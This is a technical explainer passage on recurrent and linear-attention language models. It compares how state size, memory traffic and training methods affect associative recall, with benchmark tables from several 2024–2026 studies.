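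Recurrent states cause similar memory traffic. Lin, Sun and Sun (2026) calculate in *DeltaLog* that updating a state of 32-bit numbers takes only about half an operation per byte moved. In their tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with Gated DeltaNet layers, on texts of about 1,000 tokens, updating the states took 25% of the generation time with 64 requests and 45% with 256.

### What the 24-layer model could achieve

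Memory traffic sets a simple lower limit on the time for one step, in which each request gets one new token. If the weights take $w$ bytes, the batch has $n$ requests, and the GPU moves $m$ bytes of cache or state for each request, then

$$\text{time per step} \ge \frac{w + nm}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

The illustrative model from the first section has about 1.3 billion parameters, or 2.6 GB of weights. After 4,096 tokens, its cache takes 805 MB as a transformer, and its state takes 12.6 MB as a recurrent model. Attention reads the cache and adds one token to it, while the recurrent model reads and rewrites its whole state, so it moves 25.2 MB per token. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, this gives the following limits:

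| What each request stores | Size after 4,096 tokens | Requests that fit | Tokens per second, 1 request | Tokens per second, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 805 MB | 96 | 980 | 4,000 |
| Cache shared by groups of eight heads | 101 MB | 770 | 1,240 | 24,000 |
| Recurrent state | 12.6 MB | 6,150 | 1,280 | 51,000 |
| Recurrent state, eight times larger | 101 MB | 770 | 1,200 | 14,000 |

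For a single request, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights, so the kind of memory makes little difference. With 64 requests, the recurrent model can generate nearly 13 times as many tokens as the transformer with a full cache. It can generate only about twice as many as a transformer with shared keys and values at this length, though the gap grows as the text gets longer.

If capacity grows in proportion to state size, as it did in the recall experiments, the eightfold state could hold eight times as many pairs. But the maximum speed for 64 requests would fall from 51,000 to 14,000 tokens per second, below that of the transformer with a shared cache. The state and the cache are the same size at 4,096 tokens, but only the state has to be rewritten for each new token, so the recurrent model is faster only when the text is longer than 8,192 tokens.

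Some methods reduce this overhead without changing what the model can recall. Lin and colleagues save the last few updates in a short log and rewrite the full state only occasionally. The GPU still reads the state at every step, so serving is only 1.05 to 1.20 times as fast. *Mamba-3* (2026) describes an update that writes several inputs into the state at once, which uses idle arithmetic units and adds little time. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) presents a chip design that permanently holds 2 MB of recurrent state beside its arithmetic units, so the state never has to be moved.

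### Recall against state size in six architectures

Arora and colleagues measured the trade-off between recall and memory in their 2024 paper. They trained small models on MQAR inputs of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 key-value pairs, then tested them on 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. The models used softmax attention, sliding-window attention, Mamba, H3, Hyena or a new design, Based. For each type, the researchers varied settings such as model width or attention window length and plotted accuracy against the bytes of memory used during generation.

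Within each type of model, more memory nearly always improved recall. Softmax attention had perfect recall, but its memory grew with the input. Recall also differed considerably between types of model with equal memory. Mamba used a small state better than any earlier design, and Based did better still. H3 and Hyena had much worse recall for their size.

The longest tests had four times as many tokens and pairs as the training examples, so these curves could reflect a model's trouble with unfamiliar lengths as well as the capacity of its state. This may explain why the differences were so large. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained six newer types of recurrent layer on the same numbers of pairs used in their tests, the layers reached nearly the same capacity per number stored in the state.

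### How Based enlarges its state

Based combines linear attention over the whole text with softmax attention over the last 64 tokens. Its linear attention uses a feature map, a fixed function $\phi$ applied to every query and key before the layer multiplies them. Arora and colleagues chose the function so that the product follows the first three terms of the Taylor series for the exponential:

$$\phi(q)^\top \phi(k) = 1 + q^\top k + \frac{(q^\top k)^2}{2} \approx \exp(q^\top k)$$

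To produce the squared term, the function has to include the products of all pairs of entries. A key with two entries, $(a, b)$, becomes

$$\phi(k) = \left(1,\; a,\; b,\; \tfrac{a^2}{\sqrt 2},\; ab,\; \tfrac{b^2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

The state matrix has one row for each entry of the mapped key, so it now has six rows instead of two. Based uses keys with 16 entries, which the mapping expands to 153 (the constant 1, the 16 original entries and their 136 distinct products). This makes the state almost ten times as large but adds no learned weights.

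The approximation is close only for small products. In the first section's example of one good match among a thousand poor ones, the Taylor version gives the match 2.4% of the weight, compared with 1% for plain linear attention and 89% for softmax attention. The larger state probably helps more than the approximation does. In the MQAR tests, two much simpler feature maps gave about as much recall as the Taylor map at the same state size, but they needed more parameters to reach that size.

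The 64-token window handles tasks for which linear attention is too imprecise, such as comparing neighbouring tokens. Its cache never holds more than 64 tokens, so the total memory stays fixed. Arora and colleagues chose this length because GPUs multiply matrices in small tiles, and on an H100 a 64 by 64 product takes about as long as a 16 by 16 one.

Based also has layers with short convolutions, which mattered more than the window in one comparison of 360-million-parameter models. The full model correctly answered 11.7% of the questions about FDA documents. Removing the window lowered the score to 10.2%, while removing the convolutions lowered it to 2.4%.

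Larger mapped keys improved the prediction of repeated word pairs. Perplexity on these tokens fell from 2.18 to 2.00 as the number of entries rose from 45 to 561. FDA scores varied between 11.7% and 20.9% with no steady trend, so small differences on that benchmark are weak evidence about models of this size.

### Speed and recall at 1.3 billion parameters

Arora and colleagues then trained three larger models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. They measured speed on an H100 and tested recall on SWDE, FDA and repeated word pairs in ordinary text.

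| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |
| Prompt tokens read per millisecond | 103.5 | 161.7 | 112.2 |
| SWDE accuracy | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| FDA accuracy | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Perplexity on repeated pairs | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity on all tokens | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |

Based generated text at 95% of Mamba's speed and got nearly twice as many answers right on the FDA test. On that test, the transformer was still three times as accurate as Based.

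The 24-fold difference in generation speed probably overstates how much the cache alone slows generation. In the same study, a 360-million-parameter transformer generated 23.82 tokens per millisecond, half as many as Based at that size. The larger transformer was 24 times slower than the smaller one, although it had less than four times as many parameters. The larger weights and cache can't easily explain this drop, so the software or a shortage of GPU memory may have contributed. Many transformers now also share keys and values between heads, which further reduces Based's speed advantage.

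The recall gap has lasted longer. Softmax attention still had a large lead on FDA in the 2026 comparison described in the previous section.

### Shrinking the state of a trained model

Comparing separately trained models doesn't show how much of a difference between them comes from the state. In *SPARE*, Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested this more directly by shrinking the state of a single model, a Gated DeltaNet with 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters. Its state, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up 48 MiB per request.

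The method projects keys and queries onto a small set of fixed directions, chosen separately for each head using sample texts. The layer then reads and updates a smaller state matrix directly, with no further training. Most of the original state's content, measured by its squared entries, lay in relatively few directions, which suggested that it could be compressed.

With 512 requests, cutting the state to 12 MiB made generation 1.78 times as fast, and cutting it to 6 MiB made it 2.55 times as fast. Accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5% to 60.4% at 12 MiB and 56.8% at 6 MiB. Average accuracy on three question-answering datasets fell from 41.0% to 32.4% and 26.4%, respectively. The speed gain was much smaller than the eightfold reduction in memory because the GPU still had to read the weights and do the model's other computations.

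The score also depends on which numbers the model keeps. An earlier method that deletes whole entries of the keys and queries scored 23.4% at 6 MiB, no better than guessing. A model trained with a small state from the start could learn to use it better than one compressed afterwards, so the losses from a small state are probably smaller than these results suggest.

### Why a larger state slows training

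In training, the model has the whole text at once, so linear-attention layers don't have to process it one token at a time. They divide it into chunks, often of 64 tokens. Within a chunk, they compare all positions directly, as attention does, and use the recurrent state only to carry information from one chunk to the next.

This removes most of the memory traffic of generation, but the model still has to multiply each query by the whole state and update the whole state with each key and value. Both kinds of work grow in proportion to the state size. A large state may also no longer fit in the GPU's fast memory. One 128 by 128 head in 32-bit numbers takes 64 KiB. A head with eight times the state takes 512 KiB, twice the capacity of the fastest memory in one of the H100's processing units, so the software has to divide it among several units.

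The usual ways to enlarge a state, such as adding heads or lengthening values, also need more learned weights because they require larger matrices. If the model's total size is fixed, this leaves fewer parameters for the rest of the model. In tests by Sieberling and colleagues, two such methods needed so many weights to make the state four times larger that the other main part of each layer had to shrink from a width of 2,816 to 640.

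A larger state takes more memory and time on every training token, even though most training texts are short and need only a small state. Developers have therefore kept states small. In two widely used 1.3-billion-parameter models, the number of values in the state is less than 2% of the number of parameters.

### Adding state after pretraining

Pretraining with a small state and enlarging it later can avoid most of the training overhead. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *StateX* with published 1.3-billion-parameter versions of gated linear attention and Mamba-2.

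For gated linear attention, the researchers merged the heads, which adds no weights. A layer with four heads has four matrices, each connecting a quarter of the key entries to a quarter of the value entries. With a single head, one matrix connects every key entry to every value entry, so it holds four times as many numbers as the four smaller matrices combined. In Mamba-2, the heads already share their keys, so the researchers instead lengthened the keys from 128 to 512 entries, which increased the parameter count by less than 1%.

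Shen and colleagues changed only some of the layers, so the total state grew by half. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens, in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and compared it with an unexpanded copy given the same extra training. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering tasks with inputs of up to 2,000 tokens, and on needle-in-a-haystack tests of up to 64,000 tokens.

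| Model | Numbers in the state | Question answering | Needle tests | Training tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 12.6 million | 43.7% | 26.0% | 129,100 |
| Expanded | 18.9 million | 45.1% | 42.2% | 122,100 |
| Mamba-2 | 25.0 million | 49.5% | 33.2% | 108,500 |
| Expanded | 37.4 million | 50.1% | 39.2% | 104,300 |

The expanded models trained 4% to 5% more slowly and generated text slightly more slowly in large batches. They showed a clear benefit in long texts but only a small one in short texts. On TriviaQA, the expanded gated-linear-attention model scored a point lower than the unexpanded version.

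Expanding more layers made the models worse. The new layers worked best when the researchers reset the affected weights and trained them again, and 10 billion tokens weren't enough to retrain many layers. This limit comes from changing the layers late, not from the size of the state. When Shen and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models from scratch, average recall rose from 15.4% with 16 heads to 26.0% with one head, which had a state 16 times as large.

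### A second key

Sieberling and colleagues enlarge the state by giving each value a second key, in a design they call triadic linear attention. The state becomes a three-dimensional block instead of a matrix. To store a value, the layer multiplies every entry of the first key by every entry of the second and every entry of the value. To read the state, it uses two queries, so in the simplest version

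$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^\top k_i)(q_t'^\top k_i')\, v_i$$

where $k'$ and $q'$ are the second key and query. Another stored value interferes strongly only if both of its keys match. If each key overlaps its query by 0.5, for example, the value has a weight of 0.25.

A second key with $E$ entries makes the state $E$ times as large. The second key has at most eight entries, while the first usually has 128, so the second adds few weights. With $E = 8$, the parameter count of a 400-million-parameter model grows by 1.2%.

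The researchers first tested small two-layer models without forget gates or convolutions on MQAR. Each doubling of $E$ roughly doubled the number of pairs a model could recall, and with $E = 16$ it recalled about 16 times as many as plain linear attention. They then trained language models of about 400 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and trained them further on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six recall tasks and perplexity on tokens 16,000 to 64,000 of books.

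| Model | State | Recall | Perplexity, late in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 26.2% | 14.15 |
| Four times the state, larger heads | 25.2 MB | 28.5% | 14.24 |
| Triadic, $E = 2$ | 12.6 MB | 28.4% | 13.95 |
| Triadic, $E = 4$ | 25.2 MB | 31.1% | 13.79 |
| Triadic, $E = 8$ | 50.3 MB | 33.1% | 13.74 |
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens | 41.6% | 13.92 |

With a second key of two entries, the model recalled about as much as one with larger heads and twice the memory. In language modelling, however, the returns diminished. A state eight times as large raised recall by 7 points, far less than the eightfold gain in capacity on MQAR would suggest, and the transformer still recalled much more. Late in long books, the largest triadic model had lower perplexity than the transformer and needed far less memory, so this is another case where good perplexity accompanies weaker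 recall.

Training time for one block of layers rose by 9% to 11% with $E = 2$ and by 28% to 30% with $E = 8$. Generation can slow down more, because the GPU has to move the whole state for every token. The $E = 8$ model with 1.3 billion parameters is the eightfold case in the calculation above, and its speed limit for 64 requests fell by nearly three quarters. Recall at that size rose from 36.1% to 44.4%.

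Expanding the state late in training also works here. When Sieberling and colleagues added the second key to a pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model just before its long-text training, recall rose to 42.0%. This increase was about three quarters of the gain from training with the larger state throughout.

### A state that grows slowly with the text

*Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed-size state with a memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The model divides the earlier text into stretches whose lengths are powers of two, with the longest furthest back, and keeps a separate state matrix for each.

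After 13 tokens, for example, there are stretches of 8, 4 and 1, and the current token has its own matrix. When the next token arrives, the model adds the two newest matrices together, which leaves stretches of 8, 4 and 2. The output is a weighted sum of what the matrices return, and the layer computes the weights from the current token.

Built this way, the 24-layer model would need at most 13 matrices per head for a text of 4,096 tokens, or 156 MiB in total, compared with 768 MiB for the full cache. For a million tokens it would need up to 252 MiB, while the cache would take 192 GiB.

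Most of this extra memory goes to recent tokens. The longest stretch always covers at least half of the earlier text, so a fact from the beginning still shares one matrix with thousands of other tokens. Because interference grows only with the square root of the number of stored pairs, splitting the text this way reduces interference for that fact by at most 29%, even if the layer ignores all the other matrices. A triadic state with $E = 8$ would reduce it by about 65%, wherever the fact appears.

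Guo and colleagues trained models of about 700 to 800 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, in texts of 16,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on two needle tests. The first requires finding one number in a long text, and the second requires picking the right entry among several similar ones.

| Test and length | Mamba-2 | Log-linear Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Log-linear Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
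|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number, 4,000 tokens | 72.4% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 100% |
| One number, 8,000 tokens | 28.0% | 68.2% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 100% |
| One number, 16,000 tokens | 18.6% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 99.6% |
| Several entries, 8,000 tokens | 18.6% | 39.8% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 83.2% |
| Several entries, 16,000 tokens | 13.6% | 21.2% | 5.2% | 10.2% | 75.2% |

The extra matrices helped most at intermediate lengths, and at 16,000 tokens all the recurrent versions did poorly. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In MQAR tests with five runs per setting, the gains were mostly a few points. A logarithmic state is also still subject to the requirement that memory grow in proportion to the number of pairs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves lower bounds for log-linear attention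 specifically.

Training takes more computation than for ordinary linear attention, because the work per token grows with the number of matrices. That work still grows more slowly than for softmax attention, and in tests on an H100 the log-linear Mamba-2 trained faster than a transformer on texts of 32,000 tokens. The software is also more complicated. Guo and colleagues did not have the resources to try other ways of weighting the matrices. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (Amin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed computing the weights with a small two-layer network, so that the model can rely more on distant stretches of text when the content depends on them.

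## Is the size of the state the limit in practice, or the training?

A larger state justifies its extra memory use only if recall errors come from a lack of space. A recurrent model may fail to recall a detail because its state is full and other associations interfere. It may also fail when its state has space left, because it did not learn during training to store the detail properly or retrieve it. For models with a few hundred million parameters and texts of a few thousand tokens, the evidence suggests that training is the main limit. Size becomes the limit when each layer has to hold thousands of unrelated associations.

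### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the two causes, researchers can change either the training or the state size while keeping the other fixed. If a change in training lets a model recall something it previously couldn't, that one success shows the state already had room for it. An improvement from a larger state is harder to interpret, because a larger state may also be easier to train. Stored pairs interfere with each other less in a larger state, so even a poor way of storing them gives the right answer more often.

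A failure in either experiment is only weak evidence that the state is too small, because a better training method might have worked. Only a counting bound rules out success under any training method, and trained models fail far below that bound.

In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) tested a standard Mamba-2 layer on lists of 32 key-value pairs. With a state of 1,024 numbers it recalled 86.7% of the values, and with a state four times as large it recalled all of them. A better learning rate raised recall with the small state to 95.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement was available without any extra memory. The first comparison alone therefore doesn't show that the small state was full.

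Falling accuracy on longer lists is ambiguous for the same reason. One of the preprint's Gated DeltaNet layers recalled all of 8 pairs, 97% of 16 and 45% of 32, as you would expect if its state were filling up. The same kind of layer, trained with a higher learning rate, recalled 87% of 32 pairs. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and most of its models have only about 29,000 parameters, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't settle the question for language models.

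### Copying with an unchanged state

The clearest success from training alone is the DeltaNet language model that Lindqvist and Orvieto fine-tuned on copying. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on repeated 4,096-token passages was about 50%, little better than when it had not seen the first copy. Fine-tuning raised this to 99.8% without changing the architecture or the size of the state. The model kept updating its state while it read the repetition.

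The passage was far too short to fill this model's state. At the measured capacity of about 3,600 pairs per layer, the model's 20 layers could hold at most about 72,000 pairs. Further training on longer passages confirmed that the state had room left. After a first round of fine-tuning on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell to 62% on passages of 16,384 tokens. A second round on passages of that length raised it to 98%.

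Having enough memory doesn't guarantee recall either. After the first round of fine-tuning, the softmax model in the same experiment copied 4,096 tokens perfectly, but its accuracy was 3% at 8,192 tokens. Its cache still held every token, but it had never learned to work with positions that far apart.

Copy training made the model a good copier, but its next-token accuracy without an earlier copy to draw on fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Recall and ordinary prediction may compete for space in the state. A simpler explanation is that the model lost other skills because it was no longer trained on them. Smaller changes to training help to decide between these explanations, because they leave most of the ordinary training in place.

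### How little ordinary text rewards recall

Only 1.7% of the tokens in these models' training text complete a rare pair that appeared earlier, and even this figure overstates how much training rewards long-range recall. For about 83% of those tokens, the pair's earlier occurrence is within the last 511 tokens, where recurrent models are only slightly worse than softmax attention. The rest make up 0.29% of the text.

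The size of the incentive follows from the loss gaps on these distant pairs, which are 0.33 nats for Kimi Delta Attention and 0.56 for gated linear attention. If either model caught up with softmax attention on all of them, its average loss would fall by

$$0.0029 \times 0.33 \approx 0.001 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.0029 \times 0.56 \approx 0.0016 \text{ nats}$$

The average loss is about 2.3 nats per token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this average, and cutting the loss on every ordinary token by 0.002 nats reduces it more than closing the whole gap in distant recall would.

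Softmax models learn recall from the same training text, however, so the signal is probably too weak only for recurrent layers, which have more to learn. An attention layer stores every token automatically and only has to learn how to search. A recurrent layer also has to learn which details to write, under which keys, and how to protect them from later tokens. It has to do this before the later text shows which details are needed, and it gets feedback on a stored detail only if the text uses it again.

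Lindqvist and Orvieto add two explanations from earlier research. Recurrent layers tend to favour recent tokens, and they blend stored values more than softmax attention does. Both tendencies would make precise recall harder to learn, but the copying experiment doesn't measure how much either contributes.

### Repeated sentences and heavier weights

If the incentive is too weak, strengthening it should improve recall without changing the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried this in two ways during the last 20% of language-model training, keeping the number of tokens and training steps the same.

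The first method, sentence repetition, copies stretches of text averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same training text, always at a sentence boundary. When copies made up about 10% of the tokens, the share of tokens that completed a repeated rare pair rose from 1.7% to 2.86%.

The second method, loss reweighting, makes some predictions count more than others. For each token, the researchers compared the probability the model gave it after reading the full text with the probability it gave when it could see at most the last 512 tokens. The weight of the token is

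$$w = \begin{cases} \min(r, 5) & \text{if } r > e \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r = \frac{p_\text{full}}{p_\text{short}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. If the full text raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its prediction counts four times. If it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the prediction counts once, because many tokens benefit a little from a longer text without needing any exact detail. The rule also requires at least 128 tokens in the short window, and dividing by the total weight keeps the average at 1.

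The table shows how Kimi Delta Attention and softmax attention responded. "Document details" is the average score on the SWDE and FDA tests, "questions" is the average score on four question-answering datasets, and perplexity is the average for WikiText and LAMBADA.

| Model | Training | Document details | Questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta | Ordinary | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
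| Kimi Delta | Repetition in last 20% | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| Kimi Delta | Reweighting in last 20% | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| Kimi Delta | Both in last 20% | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| Kimi Delta | Both throughout | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax | Ordinary | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax | Both in last 20% | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

With both methods used throughout training, the recurrent model extracted details from documents almost as well as an ordinary softmax model. It had previously scored 21% with a state of the same size. Starting early also helped smaller models of about 62 million parameters. Repetition during the last tenth of their training raised accuracy on prompts with the document's exact words by 8 points, and repetition from the start raised it by 21 points, with the same small increase in ordinary loss.

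But softmax attention benefited too. When both models received the combined treatment at the end of training, the gap on document details narrowed only from 31 to 26 points. On rare pairs last seen at least 512 tokens back, all four recurrent models overtook an ordinarily trained softmax model, but they were still 0.22 to 0.34 nats behind one given the same treatment, down from 0.33 to 0.56. Training therefore explains much of the poor recall in absolute terms, but less of the difference between the architectures.

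Perplexity rose by about 2 points in both the recurrent model and the softmax model. The softmax model has no fixed-size state in which recall could displace other information, so the increase in the recurrent model probably comes from the shift in training priorities, which is how Lindqvist and Orvieto interpret it.

The kind of recall a model practices matters as well as the share of recall tokens. Giving every repeated rare pair five times the usual weight raised these pairs' share of the total weight to about 8%, but document details improved by less than 3 points, compared with 10 for sentence repetition. Most repeated pairs are close together, so the extra weight mainly rewards short-range recall, while repeated sentences give the model practice with longer matches at many distances. More sentence repetition brought little further benefit. Increasing the target share of copied tokens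 from 10% to 22% added 1 point to document details and nearly doubled the increase in loss, and at 58% recall got worse again.

Some of the new skill was unreliable. In one needle-in-a-haystack test, the Kimi Delta model trained with both methods throughout found the number 99% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. State size probably doesn't explain the drop, since a state too small for 4,000 tokens should also be too small for 8,000. Under teacher forcing, accuracy was at least 95% at all three lengths, so the failures came mostly from starting or completing the answer. Repetition alone lowered the other three recurrent models' scores on this test at 4,000 tokens. Each setting had only one training run, so the large gains are more trustworthy than the exact ranking.

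### A narrow range of learning rates

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can determine whether a model succeeds or fails. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, varied it in more than 3,000 training runs on MQAR and copying. Two-layer transformers learned MQAR at a wide range of rates. Mamba's accuracy on it was near zero at most rates and nearly perfect within a narrow range.

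In 2023, Arora and colleagues tested only a few widely spaced learning rates, which could miss that range. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on inputs much longer than its width, although earlier results had suggested that it needed a width close to the input length. Some of the failures that earlier comparisons attributed to a lack of memory were therefore due to a poor choice of learning rate. DeltaNet was far less sensitive to the learning rate and nearly as stable as the transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba is more sensitive because its forget factors shrink the training signal from distant tokens as well as the stored contents.

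The shape of the model mattered too. These are their results on copying:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The 16% probably reflects how hard the deep, narrow Mamba is to train, rather than the size of its state. A Mamba with the same depth and width did learn to copy in the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues. The successful Mamba here is wider and so has a larger state in each layer, but total state also grows with depth. If the two larger models use the same number of state entries per channel, the one that failed has about 45% more state in total.

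A transformer can also fail at recall because of its architecture. A one-layer attention model recalled about 2% of the values in MQAR, although it kept a record of every token, and increasing its width to 2,048 didn't help. Adding a short convolution raised its accuracy to 99%.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two architectures differ mainly in how well they train rather than in what they can express. Their experiments support this for the loads tested, but those loads did not exceed the capacity of a fixed-size state. The counting bound proves that loads exceeding it exist.

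### What the short convolution adds

Boesch and Wee kept the state at 1,024 numbers and switched individual parts of a recurrent layer on and off. The short convolution made the largest difference. It adds about 500 weights and nothing to the recurrent state. The table gives recall of 32 pairs.

| Layer | Learning rate | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Same for both | 51.8% | 98.3% |
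| Gated DeltaNet | Best for each | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mamba-2 | Same for both | 15.1% | 59.2% |

At the shared learning rate, the convolution added about 45 points to both kinds of layer. Tuning the learning rate cut the gain to 13 points in Gated DeltaNet. In the simplified Mamba-2, tuning raised the version without a convolution to only 17.2%, so most of the gain remained.

This conflicts with the results of Okpekpe and Orvieto, who removed the convolution from a well-tuned Mamba and still got 98% on MQAR. The two experiments used different versions of Mamba, and Boesch and Wee's own implementation was hard to train. It reached 59.2% with a convolution, while the official implementation of the same layer reached 86.7%. It is therefore unclear whether Mamba needs its convolution for recall or just learns more easily with it.

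In either case, a full state didn't cause the low scores. Each value was one of only 26 tokens, so 32 values carry about 150 bits, or 0.15 bits per number in the state. Larger MQAR tests reached about 0.4 bits per number. The convolution improved recall by helping the layer write the right pairs into the state, which already had room for them.

### Four facts among distractors

In another experiment, Boesch and Wee used a load too small to fill the state. The input began with 4 key-value pairs, continued with distracting tokens of the same kind, and ended with one query. Three types of two-layer recurrent model scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in every run, where guessing gives 1.9%. One of these types had stored 32 pairs almost perfectly without distractors. Softmax attention answered every query correctly.

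The recurrent models did as badly on inputs of 64 tokens as on inputs of 256. Boesch and Wee conclude that the models never learned to store the pairs and ignore the distractors. Training gave them very little guidance on what to write to the state, because each input had only one answer to predict, at the end. Boesch and Wee argue that the results rule out several familiar explanations. If the state gradually lost information, the models should do better at short distances. If it overflowed, or collapsed on inputs longer than those in training, they should still handle 4 pairs at the shortest length.

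To test this, they changed the distance between the pairs and the query during training. Some inputs now had the query right after the pairs and others had it far away, while the test always used the greatest distance. This curriculum raised the accuracy of an unchanged model from 2.1% to 100%. The perfect score shows what the architecture can do, but not how often training gets there, so Boesch and Wee also counted the runs that passed 80%:

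| Input length | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Several queries per input, always at full distance | 1 of 10 |
| 64 | Random distances | 7 of 10 |
| 256 | Random distances | 0 of 9 |
| 256 | Distance grows on a fixed schedule | 4 of 5 |
| 512 | Distance grows on a fixed schedule | 0 of 6 |
| 512 | Distance grows only while accuracy holds up | 6 of 6 |

The 256-token inputs were harder in another way, because their distractors reused the original keys with different values. At 512 tokens, the fixed schedule failed every time, while another schedule succeeded every time with the same model and number of steps. Someone who tried only the fixed schedule could easily have mistaken 512 tokens for the state's limit.

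Most of these models read the input in both directions, unlike a language model that predicts the next token. A forward-only version succeeded in 5 of 10 runs at 64 tokens, so the effect doesn't depend on reading backwards. The skill may be narrow, though. Boesch and Wee describe a companion study in which they used a similar curriculum on models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Models that solved the task with the tokens they were trained on scored no better than chance with other tokens.

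### A transformer that failed with its full cache

In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a two-layer DeltaNet variant with a 32 KiB state to remember 32 new pairings in each input. It chose the right value among the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. A transformer with about the same number of parameters scored 2.8%, slightly below the 3.1% expected from guessing. These scores could be mistaken for evidence that a small fixed state recalls better than attention.

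By Larson's figures, eight tokens of the transformer's cache take up as much space as the entire recurrent state, so the 224 tokens that contain the pairings take up 28 times as much. The transformer scored no better with its full cache than with one cut to a few tokens. Larson then tried eleven combinations of model size, learning rate and training length, with up to 44.6 million parameters, and none of the models learned the task.

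Transformers in other studies solve similar tasks easily, so this one failed in training. A comparison of memory would have to start with a transformer that can do the task and then shrink its cache. Larson makes this point and claims no memory advantage over attention. The cause of the failure is still unknown, though the recurrent model had some help. Larson mixed a fixed random vector for each token into its keys, which kept different keys apart from the start of training.

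The recurrent model's failure on a harder test doesn't show that its state was full either. With 48 pairings it scored at chance, but Larson trained it for only a quarter as long, in a single run. When he erased the first layer's state in the 32-pairing model, recall disappeared, while erasing the second layer's state changed almost nothing. The first layer's state has 4,096 numbers, enough for about 128 pairings at the usual ratio of one per 32 numbers.

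The model also kept its 32 pairings through about 1,600 tokens of filler, but the filler was repetitive. With the delta rule, a repeated key mostly overwrites its own earlier value, so repetitive filler interferes little with the stored pairings. Natural text of the same length would be a much harder test.

### When the state does run out of room

State size explains the ceiling that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured on MQAR, about one pair per 32 numbers in the state, better than training does. If poor training had set this ceiling, their six types of layer would probably have stopped at different points, because their update rules are so different. The ceiling also depended on the state size and hardly at all on the number of parameters.

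A text of 4,096 tokens rarely contains enough details to fill the state of even one layer in these language models. The state's size matters more for texts of tens of thousands of tokens with many arbitrary details, such as long logs or directories. The fine-tuned DeltaNet may have been approaching this limit when it copied 77% of a 32,768-token passage. But it had trained on passages only half as long, so the unfamiliar length could equally explain the errors.

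Below the ceiling, the effects of size and training depend on each other. Good training reduces the state a task requires, because a model that has learned to ignore distractors needs room for only the four pairs instead of the pairs and every distractor. With a larger state, a model can tolerate more useless entries and poorly separated keys, which is why adding state can improve recall even in models whose state is far from full.

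Enlarging the state and changing the training have improved recall in language models by similar amounts. Sieberling and colleagues made the state eight times as large, and average recall rose by 7 points. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed only the last fifth of their Kimi Delta model's training, and average recall rose by 9 points, from 27.1% to 36.4%. The models and training texts differed, so these figures don't show which method is better. The larger state uses more memory, and the changed training raised perplexity by about 7%. Neither study tested the two methods together.

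## Which earlier tokens still reach the last position?

A recurrent model has a fixed number of bits to divide among all the tokens it has read, so the longer the text, the smaller the average share per token. The shares are rarely equal, because how much information about a token remains depends on its age, what the model has stored since, how predictable the token was, and whether the model could identify it as important. A wrong answer isn't enough to determine which of these factors caused the error, or even that the information was lost.

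### A fixed budget of bits

In a purely recurrent model, earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through $Z$, the contents of all the layers' recurrent states and short-convolution buffers. $Z$ includes the buffers because they store the vectors of the last few positions, which in the upper layers already contain information from much earlier tokens. Let $M$ be the total size of $Z$ in bits.

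The mutual information $I(X_i; Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about token $X_i$. If the $L$ tokens are independent, as in a random string, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} I(X_i; Z) \;\le\; I(X_1, \dots, X_L; Z) \;\le\; M$$

$$\text{average per token} \;\le\; \frac{M}{L}$$

The first inequality holds because independent tokens have no information in common, so the model can't save space by encoding several of them together. The second holds because $M$ bits can't carry more than $M$ bits of information. Doubling the length of the text therefore halves the limit on the average.

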